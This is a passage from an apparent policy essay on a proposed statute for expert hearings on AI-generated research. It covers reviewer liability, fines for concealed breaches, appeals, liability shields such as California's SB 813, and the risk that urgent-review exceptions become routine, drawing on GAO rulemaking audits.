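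That case offers only partial support. The driver had been streaming a television show, and a criminal charge is weak evidence of how civil courts apply the formula. A reviewer at a hearing also has hours to think, while a safety driver has seconds, and can refuse permission if the evidence is inadequate. A reviewer with 40 cases a week and no access to the run logs is in a position much closer to the driver's. The statute should therefore protect reviewers from liability for flaws that the submitter's files concealed, and let them refuse a case when they lack the time or files to examine it.

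### How liability changes a reviewer's choices

If reviewers were personally liable for every flaw they missed, few would take the job. With the workload assumed earlier, even a careful medium-tier reviewer would miss about 2.8 harmful flaws a year. If each caused $1 million of damage, the reviewer would owe $2.8 million a year while earning $240,000 in fees. Insurance wouldn't help, because the premium would have to exceed the fees.

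The following comparison is a judgement about incentives, since nobody appears to have tested these arrangements on research hearings.

| Arrangement | Incentive to refuse | Incentive to approve | Willingness to take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer pays for any missed flaw | Very strong, even for sound work, because a wrong refusal costs the reviewer nothing | Weak, except where an employer applies pressure | Very low, except among people with nothing to lose |
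| The submitter pays | Moderate for its own employees, and slight for outsiders | Strong for employees if a release is worth more than the likely damages | High |
| The submitter pays, and reviewers who followed the procedure are safe | Depends on how demanding the procedure is | Stronger if completing a checklist is enough | High |

The third arrangement is the best starting point, but it should protect reviewers only if they did the work they recorded. It would still cover a reviewer who honestly recalculated the error rate but missed a subtle flaw. A reviewer who recorded a recalculation that never happened would lose the protection and face suspension, even if the research was sound.

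### Fines and confessions

In *Lnu*, the court fined Sethi and his colleague William Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also declare, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used in a filing and that the filing's citations are real.

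The Ninth Circuit attributed the severity of the sanctions to the pair's repeated false statements rather than to the original errors. It said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had admitted using AI when they first tried to correct the brief. A hearing statute should also reward companies that confess promptly, because a regulator will often struggle to discover that a company has used AI-generated research internally.

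The discount for confessing a breach should leave a laboratory better off than if it stayed silent, but worse off than if it had held the hearing. Suppose a laboratory would gain $1 million by skipping a hearing, and the regulator detects one such breach in ten. A fine must exceed $10 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. If the fine for a concealed breach is $20 million, a laboratory that stays silent pays an average of $2 million, for a net loss of $1 million. If it confesses, gives up its $1 million gain and pays another $500,000, its net loss is $500,000, which it would have avoided by holding the hearing.

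Fines probably work better against this sort of calculation than against carelessness. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides filed citations that AI had invented. A federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026 and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to Steptoe. Yet the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, wrote in 2026 that despite the publicity the problem "shows no sign of abating". A lawyer who trusts the citations doesn't expect a penalty, so a larger one may make little difference. The same would be true of a reviewer who believes the AI system is always right.

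### Pausing and undoing the use

When a regulator finds research in use without a hearing, that use and anything built on the research should normally pause until a hearing takes place. If the hearing then refuses permission, the submitter should have to restore the earlier state. This is easy for a dashboard chart. For a model trained on unapproved data, it means returning to the previous model or paying for another training run. If patients have already taken a drug, the submitter can't undo that and should instead have to tell them and monitor their health.

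An automatic pause can do harm. Removing an unapproved security fix would reopen the vulnerability, and stopping a treatment halfway could be worse than finishing it. The regulator therefore needs the power to leave research in use, under conditions, until the hearing. *Lnu* is a good model because the court granted the clients' petition despite the defective briefs and punished the lawyers separately. Likewise, patients shouldn't lose a sound treatment because their hospital skipped a hearing.

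A reviewer who approved work without examining it should face suspension, but only after seeing the evidence and having a chance to answer it. Six months, as in *Lnu*, seems a reasonable start for a first offence. Other reviewers should recheck the suspended reviewer's approvals, beginning with high-tier work still in use. But in a field with only six eligible specialists, one suspension removes a sixth of the reviewing capacity, so the regulator will be tempted to overlook the offence. Publishing the results of misconduct inquiries would make it harder for the regulator to do so.

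### Appeals

A submitter should be able to appeal a refusal on the grounds that a reviewer had a conflict of interest, made a clear factual error, did not give adequate reasons or demanded something outside the statute. New evidence should go back to the original reviewers, who can assess it fastest. The appeal panel should be drawn at random from the same register as those reviewers and should see the first decision. The research must stay out of use during the appeal, or submitters would appeal just to use it while they wait.

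Appeals can weaken the rule even when the panels are fairly good. Suppose reviewers catch 30 percent of harmful flaws, submitters appeal every refusal, and panels wrongly overturn one correct refusal in five. The share of harmful flaws stopped then falls to 24 percent. Appeals against wrong approvals could offset this, but the submitter has no reason to bring one and others may not know the hearing took place. The regulator should therefore be able to appeal too, for example when a random recheck finds a serious flaw. A court could hear a final appeal on whether the panel followed the law and gave reasons that fit the evidence, without deciding the science again.

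### Whether approval should protect the submitter

A submitter sued after a hearing will want to argue that qualified people approved the research. The court should consider that argument but not treat it as decisive. If hearings catch only three in ten serious flaws, approval is weak evidence that the research is safe. The submitter also keeps learning after the hearing, as patients report side effects or a model behaves oddly, and full protection from liability would reduce its incentive to act on what it learns.

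The strongest reason for a shield is that companies may disclose less without one. If a submitter hands over its failed runs, a plaintiff can later use them against it. Legal certainty could also encourage investment in useful research. Htin favours limited protection, in which compliance with a recognised standard counts as initial evidence of reasonable care.

California's legislators considered this trade-off in SB 813. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes an early version as a "certification shield", which would have given certified AI developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. One draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. The final law omits both provisions and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim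 that AI caused harm.

That wording would suit a hearing statute. The case for a shield is stronger under SB 813, which Senator McNerney's office calls a voluntary framework, because companies need some reason to take part, whereas hearings would be compulsory. The hearing statute could deny any benefit from the approval to a submitter that withheld material files. It could spare a submitter that disclosed everything from punitive damages, but that submitter would still have to compensate the people it harmed.

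### Urgent cases

Some research can't wait for a full hearing. Suppose attackers are exploiting a hole in hospital software, causing $100,000 of damage a day, and an agent has written a fix. One in fifty fixes like this has a harmful flaw, which would cost $50 million on average. A five-day hearing that caught 30 percent of flaws would prevent $300,000 of expected harm but allow $500,000 of damage during the wait. A four-hour check that caught only 10 percent would prevent $100,000 of expected harm and allow about $17,000 of damage. In this example, a quick check is better than a full hearing or no review.

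A duty panel of three reviewers could hear urgent cases. They would examine the weakest step in the research, question the team and decide within hours. Keeping three seats filled around the clock takes 504 hours a week, or 17 people working 30 hours each, so submitters would have to share a panel whose members were mostly on call at home. The panel might lack a specialist in the field, so it would need a list of experts to telephone.

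Provisional approval allows limited use after a limited examination. In an outbreak, a panel might allow an AI-designed dose for the first 50 patients, specify which side effects would end the trial and schedule a full hearing within two weeks. This suits treatments better than security fixes, because a hospital can treat patients in small groups, but every computer without the fix stays vulnerable.

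A hearing after the fact is the fastest and most dangerous option. The submitter acts at once, notifies the regulator within an hour and defends the decision later. By then people may depend on the result, and reviewers may hesitate to condemn something already in use. The rule should allow this option only if staff can reverse the action, which excludes a first dose in humans, and if serious harm would otherwise occur before the duty panel could meet.

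### How an exception becomes routine

US agencies have long used an exception of this kind. They must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before making it final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016), they can skip these steps if they find, for good cause, that the steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

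Federal agencies have often skipped prior notice. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*, an audit of regulations published in 1997, found that about half of 4,658 final actions had none. Most of these actions appeared to involve administrative or technical matters, but they included 11 of the year's 61 major rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that from 2003 to 2010, agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without notice. Among those issued without notice, agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules and 61 percent of the others, or a little over a quarter of all rules in each class.

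The latest audit is more reassuring about how often agencies use the emergency exception. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment, from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them, about 7 percent of the period's 1,177 major rules. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the audit covered fewer kinds of rule. Use of expedited rules rose sharply during the pandemic and then returned to roughly its earlier level, which is how an emergency exception should work.

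Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 rules, but they never followed 64 of the rules (55 percent) with a final rule that could respond to those comments. In the 2012 audit, agencies had neither responded to comments nor issued a follow-up on 26 of 77 major rules, including one that had drawn 4,627 comments. Some rules may have needed no change, and GAO didn't judge whether good cause was justified. But when agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. An agency whose interim rule is already in force has little reason to finish the process, and a submitter with provisional approval would have even less.

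Suppose the example laboratory used an urgent route for 27 percent of its 50 monthly high-tier contributions, the rate at which agencies used one for major rules from 2003 to 2010. If 55 percent of those never got a full hearing, about seven dangerous contributions a month would stay in use after only a hurried check.

Permission under an urgent route should expire automatically, after 14 days for instance, unless a full hearing renews it. Expiry should stop new uses but not interrupt a patient's treatment or remove a working security fix. In those cases, a daily fine could push the submitter to complete the hearing. The submitter shouldn't be able to restart the permission period by making a small change and filing again.

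The grounds need to be narrower than "contrary to the public interest", which agencies cited for 75 of the 82 good-cause rules in the latest audit. A submitter should have to name the harm, say when it will occur and explain why the duty panel can't act in time. A product launch date or a self-imposed deadline shouldn't count.

The regulator should also publish how often each submitter uses the urgent route, how many permissions expire without a hearing and how many full hearings later reverse the decision. A rise in urgent use without an outbreak or a wave of attacks would justify an audit. A high count doesn't prove abuse, since a security company will have more emergencies than a chemical laboratory. Publishing these counts won't restrain a government that wants the exception used more. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without notice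 and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it, and GAO says the long-term effect is not yet known.
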